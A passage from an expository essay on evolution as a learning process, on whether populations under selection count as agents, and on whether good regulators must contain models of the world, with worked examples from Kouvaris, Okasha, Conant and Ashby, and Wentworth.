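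This memory is small. With 16 traits, the *Reimplementation* found that 96% of random embryos developed into a stored form (or its mirror image, with every sign reversed) after selection for three targets, but only 2% did after selection for four. These are averages of only three runs, and the results depended heavily on which targets came up. The memory also depends on σ, because if genes' influences simply add up, development tends to produce an average of past targets, which may suit none of the environments.

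The network could also produce forms that selection had never favoured. When each quarter of a target contained either a loop or a stalk, development went on to produce new combinations of loops and stalks.

### Memorising and generalising

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) investigated when such a network generalises and when it only memorises. Their targets were insect-like figures with four parts, such as antennae or forewings, each present or absent. Four traits encoded each part, for example + + − − for present and − − + + for absent. They selected for only three insects from a class of eight, one at a time, and then checked which insects development produced from random starting activities. The result depended on how often the target changed.

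| Generations between changes | What development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One insect with the commonest version of each part, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three other insects from the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target |

No rate of change led development to produce the whole class. At a moderate rate, development first got better at producing both the three targets and the other insects. It then kept improving at the targets but got worse at the rest. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, which happens when a system learns accidental features of its examples and so does worse on new cases.

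With three examples, such accidents are unavoidable. The four traits within a part always vary together, while antennae and forewings vary independently across the whole class. But because three is an odd number, antennae and forewings cannot match exactly as often as they differ in three insects. Selection then builds a weak link between the two parts that reflects only which environments happened to occur.

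Kouvaris and colleagues tried several remedies from machine learning. Adding random noise to the target in every generation helped a little, but it only delayed overfitting. They also made links between genes costly, so that

fitness = match to the target − λ × cost of the links,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. If the cost depends on the squares of the link strengths, it falls mainly on strong links and leaves many weak ones in place. This helped about as much as noise, and the improvement lasted. If the cost depends on the absolute strengths, it pushes all links towards zero equally. The weak, accidental links disappear, while the strong links within each part survive.

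With this second kind of cost, development produced all eight insects, including one that it could not produce under the other conditions. When Kouvaris and colleagues fixed the links and let only the starting activities evolve, these populations also reached new targets much faster. But the cost had to be moderate, because the network learned nothing when it was too high.

### Overfitness

Selection can also act against complexity that does not directly reduce fitness. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) shows how, using the correspondence between the replicator equation and Bayes' theorem. In its model, each type of organism follows a rule that turns a cue, such as temperature, into a trait, such as membrane thickness. A rule's complexity is the number of parameters it needs. The environment has an ideal rule with its own complexity, and random noise also affects fitness.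 Rappeport and Nitzan simulated 1,000 generations of competition, starting with 2,000 types at each level of complexity.

In any generation, the fittest type was usually one of the most complex, because some complex rule happened to suit that generation's cue and noise. That type typically did much worse in the next generation. The types that won in the long run were about as complex as the ideal rule. Rappeport and Nitzan call the disadvantage of excessive complexity "overfitness".

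They explain it by dividing the growth of a whole class of equally complex types into two factors:

F = f × (x / x′).

Here f is the fitness of the class's best type in that generation, and x and x′ are that type's share of the class before and after selection. Suppose the best type in a simple class has a fitness of 1.2, and its share rises from 50% to 52%. The class then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 50/52 = 1.15. Suppose the best type in a complex class has a fitness of 1.5, but its share rises only from 1% to 1.5%. The class's growth factor is then 1.5 × 1/1.5 = 1, so it stays the same size. The complex class falls behind the simple one even though its best type is fitter, because that type is rare. A different rare type will probably be the best in the next generation.

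Rappeport and Nitzan also find that frequent changes in the environment favour simpler organisms. But their model has no mutation, so it shows which existing rules survive, not whether a lineage produces better new ones. Overfitness also differs from the overfitting that Kouvaris and colleagues found. An overfitted insect population does well as long as its familiar environments keep returning, whereas Rappeport and Nitzan's overly complex types lose even when the ideal rule never changes.

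### Evolvability as a by-product

None of these simulations rewarded evolvability. Kouvaris and colleagues represented a whole population by one genotype, and a mutant replaced it only if it was fitter in the current environment, so more evolvable lineages could not outcompete less evolvable ones. Each change to a link between genes persisted because it was an advantage at the time, and any help it gave in later environments was a side effect. This answers the objection about foresight. Watson and colleagues agree that a link cannot form because of a future benefit.

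Evolvability is then a by-product. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* evolvability but not selection *for* it. The same is true of generalisation in an artificial neural network, since training rewards the network only for its performance on the examples it receives. So evolvability can be a by-product and still count as generalisation. But because it is a by-product, nothing protects it when present fitness favours something else. In the simulations without noise or costly links, continued selection eroded it.

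The choice of environments is a more serious problem. Kouvaris and colleagues built every target from the same four parts, so new combinations of old parts were bound to be useful. If the next environment had required half-length forewings, a network that made only full wings or none would have done worse than one with no bias. The penalty on links also worked so well because the parts were independent. Kouvaris and colleagues acknowledge that such biases are not guaranteed to help and have to suit the problem. Real environments do have some reusable structure, since matching legs are useful on both plains and hills, but a simulation cannot show how much.

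Draghi and Whitlock (2012) simulated populations that had evolved plasticity, the ability to develop differently in different conditions. These populations had more genetic variation than populations from a constant environment, and when the best values of two traits changed together, the traits also tended to vary together. Yet the plastic populations did not respond to selection much faster.

Watson and colleagues note that a network of springs that weaken under stress would come to reflect the forces acting on it in much the same way. This makes the mechanism more believable in genes, but it also means that a system can have it without being alive or reproducing, which is another reason not to read too much into the word "learning" here.

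### Learning within a lifetime

What individuals learn can also affect how their lineage evolves. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive and breed, and that selection can then favour descendants that have the behaviour innately. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Batali and Grundy stress in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) that it does not require animals to inherit what their parents learned.

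The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated how learning affects evolution in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their 1,000 organisms had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one switch in a simple neural network. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of switch settings was useful, and getting 19 switches right was worth no more than getting none right.

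An allele could set its switch correctly, set it incorrectly or leave it undecided. At the start, about half the alleles were undecided and a quarter were of each other kind. During its life, an organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided switches, and it stopped if it found the right combination. Its fitness was

1 + 19n/1000,

where n was the number of trials it had left. An organism born with the right combination scored 20, and one that never found it scored 1.

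Without learning, a population of 1,000 random genotypes would produce the right combination about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would then break it up. With learning, each organism in the first generation had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding it, so one would succeed every two generations or so. Learning also raised the fitness of organisms that had only part of the combination. Average fitness is about 7.9 with ten correct alleles and ten undecided ones, and about 11.6 with eleven correct and nine undecided.

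Within a few dozen generations, the incorrect alleles had almost disappeared and the correct ones had become much more common. Many undecided alleles remained, because learning had made them nearly harmless. An organism with five undecided alleles needs only about 32 trials on average, and replacing one of them with a correct allele raises its fitness only from 19.4 to 19.7.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows that learning can guide evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but the problem they chose suits the effect unusually well. Each gene in the simulation controlled one connection. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, but the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so most learned changes have no gene that could directly make them innate.

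Batali and Grundy point out another simplification. The experimenters decided when an organism had found the answer and should stop learning. A real animal has to judge this by vicarious selectors such as pain, which must evolve too. Batali and Grundy therefore let the evaluation evolve along with the behaviour, in three artificial worlds with 16 states and four possible actions. In some of these worlds, but not all, the learners outperformed populations with only innate behaviour, and the learners' own innate behaviour improved over the generations.

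Prosser (2022) connects the Baldwin effect with the evolution of gene networks. In his models, learning guided the evolution of links between innate behaviours, and successful combinations appeared faster and more consistently than without learning.

### Evolution as learning at every level

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, make the much broader claim that evolution is a learning process that happens on several timescales at once. The environment changes fastest, an organism's traits more slowly, and its genes most slowly. The slower levels absorb information from the faster ones, then pass back information that helps the organism predict its surroundings.

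"Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning" begins by proposing seven principles as necessary for a universe that anyone could observe. The first is that every evolving system has a loss function, a quantity that evolution reduces, just as training reduces a neural network's errors. The next three are that variables change at different speeds, that wide gaps separate these speeds, and that slower variables can summarise faster ones. For example, an animal can use the smell of water to decide whether to drink it, without knowing anything about molecules. The last three are that systems can take in useful variables and exclude harmful ones, that units carrying information can replicate, and that information flows between levels.

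Vanchurin and colleagues claim to derive the main features of life, including natural selection, from these principles. They also derive a general version of the Central Dogma of molecular biology, which says that sequence information passes from DNA and RNA to proteins and never back. In their version, genes still guide the faster levels, but they also gain information from those levels through learning over many generations.

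Vanchurin and colleagues' derivation of replication is less impressive than it sounds, because replication is already one of their seven principles, although they argue that the principles follow naturally from the theory of learning. The loss function is also an assumption, and they admit that it might appear almost trivial in so general a form. The assumption may also fail in some cases. If three types beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, their shares of the population can cycle forever. No fixed function of those shares can fall throughout the cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the shares do.

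Kouvaris and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to test, since they specify conditions under which a population should adapt faster.

### Evidence from organisms

Selection can change which traits vary together only if organisms differ genetically in how their traits are linked. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) review evidence that they do. The same allele may push two traits in the same direction, in opposite directions or not together at all, depending on the other genes present.

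There is also evidence that selection changes these links. Svensson (2021) reports that predators can favour particular combinations of behaviour in stickleback fish, which makes the behaviours more tightly correlated. In some domesticated animals, personality traits that were correlated in their ancestors no longer are. Neither finding shows that the animals became better at adapting to new environments.

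*Pheidole* ants provide the most striking case of apparent memory. Experimenters induced several species to produce supersoldiers, a caste of unusually large soldiers. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, a review of how development affects evolution, suggests that the ants had kept an unused developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years. Mutations would normally damage genes that did nothing for so long, so the ants probably use much of the same machinery for something else, such as making ordinary soldiers. The experiments brought back an old form and did not produce a new one.

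A classic experiment by the biologist Conrad Waddington bears on the Baldwin effect. He raised fruit fly larvae in nearly lethal concentrations of salt and bred from the survivors for 21 generations. Afterwards, the organs that regulate salt were larger than in unselected flies, even when the larvae grew up on ordinary food. A response to the environment had become partly innate, although it was a bodily change rather than a learned one.

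To test whether a lineage generalises, researchers would have to measure the effects of new mutations, because selection has already removed many variants from wild populations. They could evolve one group of microbes in several environments with a common structure and another group in environments with no common structure, then move both to a new environment that has the first group's structure. If Kouvaris and colleagues are right, the first group should adapt faster, as long as its earlier environments did not change too quickly or too slowly.

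## Whether a population under selection is itself an agent

A lineage that adapts to its surroundings, and may get faster at adapting, looks something like an agent. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace's *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* set out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had reached independently, and compared selection to a control device, the governor of a steam engine.

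A governor has two heavy balls that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Wallace noticed that animals weak in one respect tend to be strong in another. Birds with weak feet have powerful wings, for example, and animals without defensive weapons are often fast. He argued that an animal with no strength to offset its weakness would struggle from the start and its kind would soon die out, so selection, like the governor, "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident".

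In a comment published with Wallace's essay, John Reiss says that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson read this passage as a clear description of negative feedback. Reiss adds that Wallace avoided describing selection as if it were a person. In the essay, Wallace denied that giraffes got their long necks by wanting to reach high leaves. In 1866 he urged Darwin to replace "natural selection" with "survival of the fittest" because he thought nature mostly exterminates the unfit.

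The comparison with a governor fits only part of Wallace's theory. A governor holds an engine near one speed, but Wallace also wanted to explain how varieties move further and further from the original type, and he saw no definite limit to this.

### Returning to an optimum

Suppose the birds on an island eat seeds that are easiest to crack with a beak 10 millimetres deep. In simple models of this kind of selection, the average beak depth z changes in each generation by

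Δz = k(10 − z),

where k depends on how much heritable variation there is and how steeply survival falls away from the best depth. Let k be 0.1. If a storm happens to leave birds with an average depth of 12 millimetres, the average is 11.8 in the next generation and 10.24 after twenty. A population that starts at 8 millimetres approaches 10 from below. If the seeds slowly get bigger, so that the best depth rises by 0.05 millimetres per generation, the average follows about half a millimetre behind.

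Real lineages show similar patterns. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same streamlined shape, although dolphins descend from land mammals and ichthyosaurs from land reptiles. Wallace expected domestic animals released into the wild to return to something near the original wild type or die out.

The island population even does well on a version of Powers's test for a controlled variable. Suppose birds with deeper beaks keep arriving from the mainland and raise the average by 0.2 millimetres per generation. The average would rise by 10 millimetres in fifty generations without selection, but selection makes it level off about 2 millimetres above the optimum. If an experimenter gave all the birds soft food and made sure they bred equally, selection would stop opposing the rise and the average would start climbing again. Nobody can switch off a marble's return to the bottom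 of its bowl in this way while leaving the marble and the bowl intact.

### What the loop lacks

The 10 in the equation summarises which birds survive on these seeds. Nothing on the island stores it as a reference value or compares it with the birds' beaks. A governor doesn't store a number either, since its set speed depends on the weight of the balls and the linkage to the valve, but an engineer can adjust those parts without changing the engine's load. On the island, changing the 10 means changing the seeds or something else about how the birds live, so there is no way to tell a new setting from a disturbance.

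Selection also has no sensor that could mislead it. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of science Samir Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day in response to light. They probably benefit by avoiding predators, but their cue is light, so an experimenter with a lamp could send them to a dangerous depth. The heater went wrong in the same way when someone held a candle under its thermometer. Selection has no cue that stands for the number of offspring, because it consists of differences in that number. An experimenter who changes which birds breed therefore alters selection itself rather than deceiving it.

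It is also unclear where the controller is, because the feedback loop depends heavily on the seeds, which are not part of the population. This would not have troubled Bateson, who argued in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* that Darwinian theory had chosen the wrong unit of survival by focusing on the breeding individual, the family line or the species. He thought the unit was the organism together with its environment. On that view, the island as a whole contains the feedback loop, but it is harder to say that the birds are pursuing a goal against disturbances from their surroundings.

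### Selection that lowers mean fitness

Selection can lower the mean fitness of a population, even though high fitness would be the obvious candidate for selection's goal if it had one. This can happen when an individual's success depends on what others do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

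Suppose animals meet once in random pairs, and each type breeds true. The numbers show how many offspring an animal leaves.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

If p is the share of cooperators, their fitness is 3p, the fitness of defectors is 1 + 4p, and the mean is 1 + 3p − p². Defectors always do better than cooperators, so p falls, and the mean falls with it. Starting with 90% cooperators, the replicator equation gives these results:

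| Generation | Cooperators | Mean number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

This doesn't contradict the rule that selection contributes Var(w)/w̄ to mean fitness, because the rule assumes that each type's fitness stays constant. If the fitnesses stayed at their initial values of 2.7 and 4.6, the first generation of selection would raise the mean by 0.112. But selection also makes each animal more likely to meet a defector, which reduces both fitnesses and lowers the mean by 0.187.

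The distinction matters for R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930. On the usual modern reading, the theorem covers only the direct effect of selection, which in this example is the rise of 0.112. The biologist Andy Gardner has argued from the theorem that the individual organism is an agent whose aim is to maximise its fitness. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, reports Okasha's retort that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Whatever the theorem implies about organisms, it can't show that the population is moving towards the highest mean fitness, since in this example the direct effect is positive while the mean falls.

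There may be no single quantity that selection maximises in every case. In this game the share of defectors always rises, but that is not true of every game. In a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, no function of the types' shares can keep rising.

Selection can also drive a population extinct. If the payoff for two defectors is lowered from 1 to 0.8, defectors still take over, and each generation is then a fifth smaller than the last. A population of 10,000 would shrink to less than one animal in about forty generations, unless the survivors did better as their numbers fell. Ordinary controllers also fail, as when a badly adjusted governor wrecks an engine, but selection has not broken down in the shrinking population. It still favours defectors over any cooperators that appear, and nothing in the process responds to the falling numbers.

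The all-defector population is still an attractor, because if a few cooperators are added, they disappear again. Anyone who equates goals with attractors has to say that the population's goal was a state in which its members leave little more than a quarter as many offspring as they would if all cooperated.

### The organism as agent and selection as agent

Biologists can use the language of agency in two ways. They may say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, or that Mother Nature chose spines for the cactus. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha (2018) calls the first type 1 agential thinking, which treats an organism as an agent, and the second type 2, which treats natural selection as an agent. He thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 usually is not.

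According to *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson's review of the book, Okasha treats organisms as agents because much of their behaviour is goal-directed, they respond flexibly to their surroundings, and they have adaptations. Okasha also requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. A bird's wings, eyes and beak, for example, all help the same bird survive and breed. Even a cactus can meet this condition, because it doesn't require thought.

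Birch (2019), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, reports that Okasha denies all this of selection. In Okasha's view selection is not goal-directed, and it reliably maximises something only under restrictive assumptions. In an interview for Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha describes four meanings of "agent", which show how little selection has in common with most agents:

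- An intentional agent acts on a mental representation of its goal. Selection has no mind to represent one.
- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, makes consistent choices. If it prefers rock to scissors and scissors to paper, it prefers rock to paper. With three types that beat each other in a circle, selection "prefers" paper to rock.
- An intelligent agent, in the broad sense used in research on artificial intelligence, senses its circumstances and acts accordingly. Even a thermostat qualifies. The island's birds evolve differently on different seeds, but nothing senses the seeds on the population's behalf.
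- A minimal agent does something, as opposed to having something done to it. A rat that presses a lever moves its own paw, but if a scientist reaches into the cage and moves the paw, the rat has done nothing. When large seeds starve the birds with shallow beaks, the change in the average beak seems more like the paw that the scientist moves.

A population might instead be an agent as a group, the way an organism made of cells is. Okasha accepts this only when selection within the group is so weak that its members' traits serve a common end. The most advanced insect societies may qualify. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, every evening some workers seal the nest from the outside and die in the cold, which makes their sisters safer. The population in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not qualify, because its defectors spread at the expense of everyone else.

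Wilson thinks the line between organisms and groups is less sharp than Okasha suggests. Some flowering plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. This helps the genes, because plants pass them on through seeds and not pollen, but it stops the plants from fathering offspring. If unity of purpose had to be complete, few organisms would have it. People also have conflicting aims, and nobody denies that they are agents. So unity of purpose comes in degrees, which explains why an ant colony is a hard case but gives little reason to call a population of defectors an agent.

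Birch objects that unity of purpose is too weak to explain why biologists treat something as an agent. The parts of a watch serve a common purpose, but nobody thinks of the watch as choosing anything. Birch thinks biologists treat organisms as agents because organisms are also flexible, and so face something like a choice. He regards the idea of a gene "choosing" an allele as a useful fiction, since in fact one allele spreads while others decline. The same applies to a population that "chooses" deeper beaks.

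Even an organism may not act as if it were rationally maximising its own fitness. Birch describes a case from the economist Arthur Robson. Animals of type A leave either 9 offspring or 1, with equal probability, and animals of type B leave either 8 or 1. Type A averages 5 offspring and type B averages 4.5, so an individual that wanted many offspring would rather be an A. But suppose all the A animals share the same good or bad year, while each B animal's outcome is independent. Over one good year and one bad year, the A population multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, and the B population by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Selection favours B despite its lower average. Okasha therefore treats the idea of a rational organism as a guide that can fail, even where selection has worked well.

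Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, defend agential language about selection. Dennett holds that one can fully understand natural selection only by attributing beliefs and desires to Mother Nature. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that the beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because Mother Nature always does what she "desires". A false belief can explain why a cat waits at an empty mousehole, but nothing selection does needs to be explained this way.

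Gardner (2019), in his review of Okasha's book, argues that a concept's usefulness in science matters more than its philosophical tidiness, and that the test of agential thinking is whether it leads to hypotheses that biologists can check. This argument justifies asking what a bird's beak is for, but not treating selection as an agent that aims at the good of the population, because that would lead biologists to predict, wrongly, that cooperators spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Veit agrees with Okasha that thinking of selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

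### Learning without agency

The table applies several definitions of goal-directedness and agency to the island's birds.

| Definition | Does the population meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Heylighen: goal as an attractor far from equilibrium | Yes | The average returns to 10 millimetres while the birds have food to live and breed |
| Nagel: persistence, plasticity and independence | Probably | An experimenter can separate beak depth from breeding success |
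| Powers: controlled variable | In part | Selection opposes the disturbance, but nothing senses beak depth |
| Babcock and McShea: goal-directed | Yes | The island's conditions guide the population |
| Babcock and McShea: agent | No | The guidance comes mainly from outside the population |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: agent | No | The population does not regulate itself so as to continue |
| Kenton and colleagues: agent | Arguably | Its members' behaviour would evolve differently if it had different effects |

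A population near a stable optimum meets the simplest cybernetic definitions of goal-directedness. Okasha writes that Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution is in any sense goal-directed, which is right if a goal requires a plan but too strong under these definitions. However, the state a population approaches depends on its circumstances, so evolution as a whole has no goal.

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives the best case for calling a lineage an agent. The descendants of the starving *E. coli* could adapt to the new effects of swimming towards food, and if swimming made no difference to survival, selection would not change it. In this respect a lineage is like a training process. The requirement that an agent pursue something for its own sake is harder to meet, because offspring affect the lineage's later behaviour only by making up the next generation. If an experimenter replaced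 every new generation with randomly chosen cells, the lineage would stop adapting, however many offspring the best swimmers had left.

Learning, in the narrow sense of improving through experience, requires less than agency. After a few dozen generations on new seeds, the island's birds crack them better because of what happened to earlier birds. If that history counts as experience, the population has learned, and it needed no stored goal or interest in surviving to do so. The population of defectors has also changed because of its history, but it has got worse if the measure is how many offspring its members leave.

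## Whether good control requires a model of the world

Selection gave the island's birds better beaks but no knowledge of seeds. Planning requires more, because a planner needs a model to predict the results of its possible actions. If every successful controller needed a model, selection for good control would also produce the model that planning requires. Several theorems seem to show that it would, but they use "model" in different senses.

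Suppose a rat regularly turns left at a fork and finds food there. Someone who credits it with a model of the maze might be making any of three claims:

- An observer can describe the rat as if it believed that the food is on the left.
- The rat contains a model, so that a researcher could work out from its brain or its behaviour where each arm leads.
- The rat uses a model to predict where each arm leads, and compares the results before it turns.

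Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and only the last describes planning.

### Enough responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve. Suppose a dial with positions 0 to 7 should stay at 0. Someone turns it forward by 0 to 7 places, each equally likely, and the regulator can then leave it alone or turn it back four places. At best, the dial ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on how far it was turned.

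No rule for choosing between the two responses can limit the eight disturbances to fewer than four final positions. Under either response, the eight disturbances lead to eight different positions, so at most two disturbances can end at the same position, one for each response.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, express the law in terms of variety V, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states:

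V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

For the dial, this is 3 bits − 1 bit = 2 bits, or four outcomes. With eight responses, the regulator could always return the dial to 0.

The law holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. If the dial has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any position, a single response is enough for all eight disturbances.

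A regulator also needs information about which disturbance has occurred. If it has all eight responses but can only detect whether the dial moved by less than four places, it can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. But if it can distinguish the disturbances and has enough responses, it needs only a rule that links each disturbance to a response, so requisite variety doesn't imply that it can predict anything.

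### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

They measured success by the entropy of the outcome Z, which is its average surprise in bits:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)).

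Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and an outcome that never varies has zero. By this measure, a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible.

The theorem itself is modest. Suppose the outcome depends only on the system's state S and the regulator's response R, and the regulator chooses its response with probabilities that depend on S. Then the simplest of the most successful regulators always give the same response to the same state, so that

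R = h(S)

for some function h.

The proof works because random choices between different outcomes add entropy. Suppose a system has two equally likely states. In one, the outcome is always A. In the other, the regulator tosses a coin between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. A then occurs three quarters of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose A, the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes responses with different outcomes can lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is more common overall. A regulator might also mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. Without such mixing, the regulator has one response for each state.

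The function h is the only "model" in the theorem, and it may assign the same response to every state, as when a regulator presses the dial's reset button whatever has happened. That regulator is perfectly successful and very simple, but its response carries no information about the dial's position. It isn't isomorphic with the dial, because an isomorphism would need a different response for each position.

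The theorem also assumes that the regulator already knows the state of the system. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator would count as a model even if it merely copied the state as its response. The theorem does not cover every good regulator either, since one that makes harmless random choices can be just as successful.

Because the theorem judges a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, a regulator that does nothing can count as good. In the LessWrong comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing leaves the streets always full, which gives an entropy of zero. Another commenter replies that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular,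 and that Conant and Ashby never claimed otherwise. This defends the definition, but the slogan then has little bearing on regulators that pursue a particular goal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 guide to the proof, criticizes the original paper for not clearly stating what it shows.

### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, and lets it see only some data X, such as a smell, instead of the state S. The best response then depends only on the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data. If two smells make food equally likely, the simplest of the best regulators responds to both in the same way. It behaves like a regulator that calculates the posterior and then acts, but it might go straight from the smell to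 the action without calculating anything in between. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* follows up this work on regulators with imperfect knowledge.

In Wentworth's main repair, the regulator observes X, stores some information M, and then loses access to X. It later receives further information Y, which determines the task, and must choose its response using only M and Y.

Suppose a rat sniffs at a closed box in the evening. Given the smell, the box contains 10 grams of grain with probability p and is otherwise empty. In the morning the smell has gone, and the rat can either open the box or eat y grams from an open dish. The box is better on average if 10p exceeds y. If the dish always contains 5 grams, the rat only has to remember whether p was more than a half, which takes one bit. If the dish may contain any amount up to 10 grams, the rat has to remember p exactly. If it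 stored 0.60 and 0.64 identically, it would choose wrongly in one case whenever the dish held 6.2 grams.

Wentworth proves that M must be equivalent to the posterior P(S | X) if:

- the regulator makes the best choice in every task;
- it has to store information between receiving X and learning the task;
- it stores as little information as it can;
- for any two different posteriors, at least one possible task requires different choices.

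For any two different posteriors, some task separates them, so the regulator must store them differently. It also stores as little as possible, so when two sets of data give the same posterior, it must store them in the same way. A rat that stored more than it needed would still have to store p, but it might also remember exactly what the box smelled like.

This regulator contains a model in a much more interesting sense than Conant and Ashby's. But the proof requires the rat to choose perfectly, and a rat that could tolerate small losses might round p to the nearest tenth. The rat's memory also records what is probably in the box, not how the world responds to actions. The rat may choose by comparing p with the dish, or by following a rule that links each combination of the two to an action.

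### Copying the disturbance

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises the classical version, which applies to linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes and add up. To cancel a class of disturbances completely, and to keep doing so if the system's properties vary a little, a controller that works from the error must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

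In the heated room, for example, the heater must supply 15 units of heat at zero error to hold the room at 20 degrees when it is 5 outside. The proportional heater can't do this, but a heater that accumulates past errors can, because its running total stays at the level that gives 15 units once the error has gone. If the outside temperature drops to 0 and stays there, the total grows until the heater gives 20 units and then remains constant, matching the constant temperature outside.

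Suppose instead that the outside temperature rises and falls in a smooth wave every 24 hours. To keep the error at zero, the heater's output must fall and rise in the same rhythm. But an error that is always zero gives the controller no information about the time of day, so the controller has to generate the 24-hour wave itself. A heater with an outdoor thermometer wouldn't have to, because it could follow the weather directly. An ordinary on/off thermostat doesn't need an internal copy of the wave either, because it lets the room temperature swing a little above and below its setting.

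Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more general version. It has an environment that runs by itself, a plant (the thing to be controlled, such as a room) and a controller that observes the plant. For systems without inputs, they define a model as a map μ from all the states of one system onto all the states of another, where

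μ(next state after x) = next state after μ(x).

A 12-hour clock models the hours of the day in this sense. Both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. correspond to 3 on the clock, and an hour later the day and the clock have both moved on to 4.

Baltieri and colleagues show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, under two assumptions. The first is that the system always reaches its target states and stays there. The second is that the controller then changes in a way that no longer depends on the plant. Concluding that the controller models the environment alone requires a third assumption, which they find hard to justify, that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They also think the second assumption is strong, since a heater in a draughty room must keep reacting to hold the temperature within its target range.

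They then connect this kind of model with Bayesian reasoning. When the clock is at 3, an observer can interpret it as believing that the time is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. An hour later, the corresponding belief is 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, but they change in the way a reasoner's beliefs about a changing state should.

However, the clock's beliefs never depend on observations. A person could look out of the window and rule out 3 a.m. The interpretation makes it consistent for the clock not to use such observations by giving it a crude model of time, in which 3 p.m. may be followed by either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., so looking would not help. The result shows that an engineer's internal model can have a Bayesian interpretation, but only of a very limited kind.

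### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that covers every good regulator in a setting with discrete time and no randomness. The agent need not see the whole state of its environment, and its goal may concern its own body, as when an animal regulates its temperature.

Let x be the agent's state and y the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set Q of pairs (x, y) that all satisfy the goal, such that the system never leaves Q once it is inside. An observer can then ascribe to the agent in state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states

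ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in Q}.

By the theorem, Q meets the conditions for good regulation if and only if these beliefs update consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, always imply that the goal is satisfied, and are not empty for every x.

Suppose the goal is to keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees. A thermostat turns the heater on at 18, turns it off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. After each reading, the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees if the heater is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 18 to 20 degrees whenever the heater is on.

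If the next reading is 20, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The thermostat stays in the same state, so the belief ascribed to it is still that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, because the wider belief is still true.

Their theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. If the doorstop works, an observer can ascribe to it an unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose ascribed beliefs would change with each clue and reflect what the detective knows about the case.

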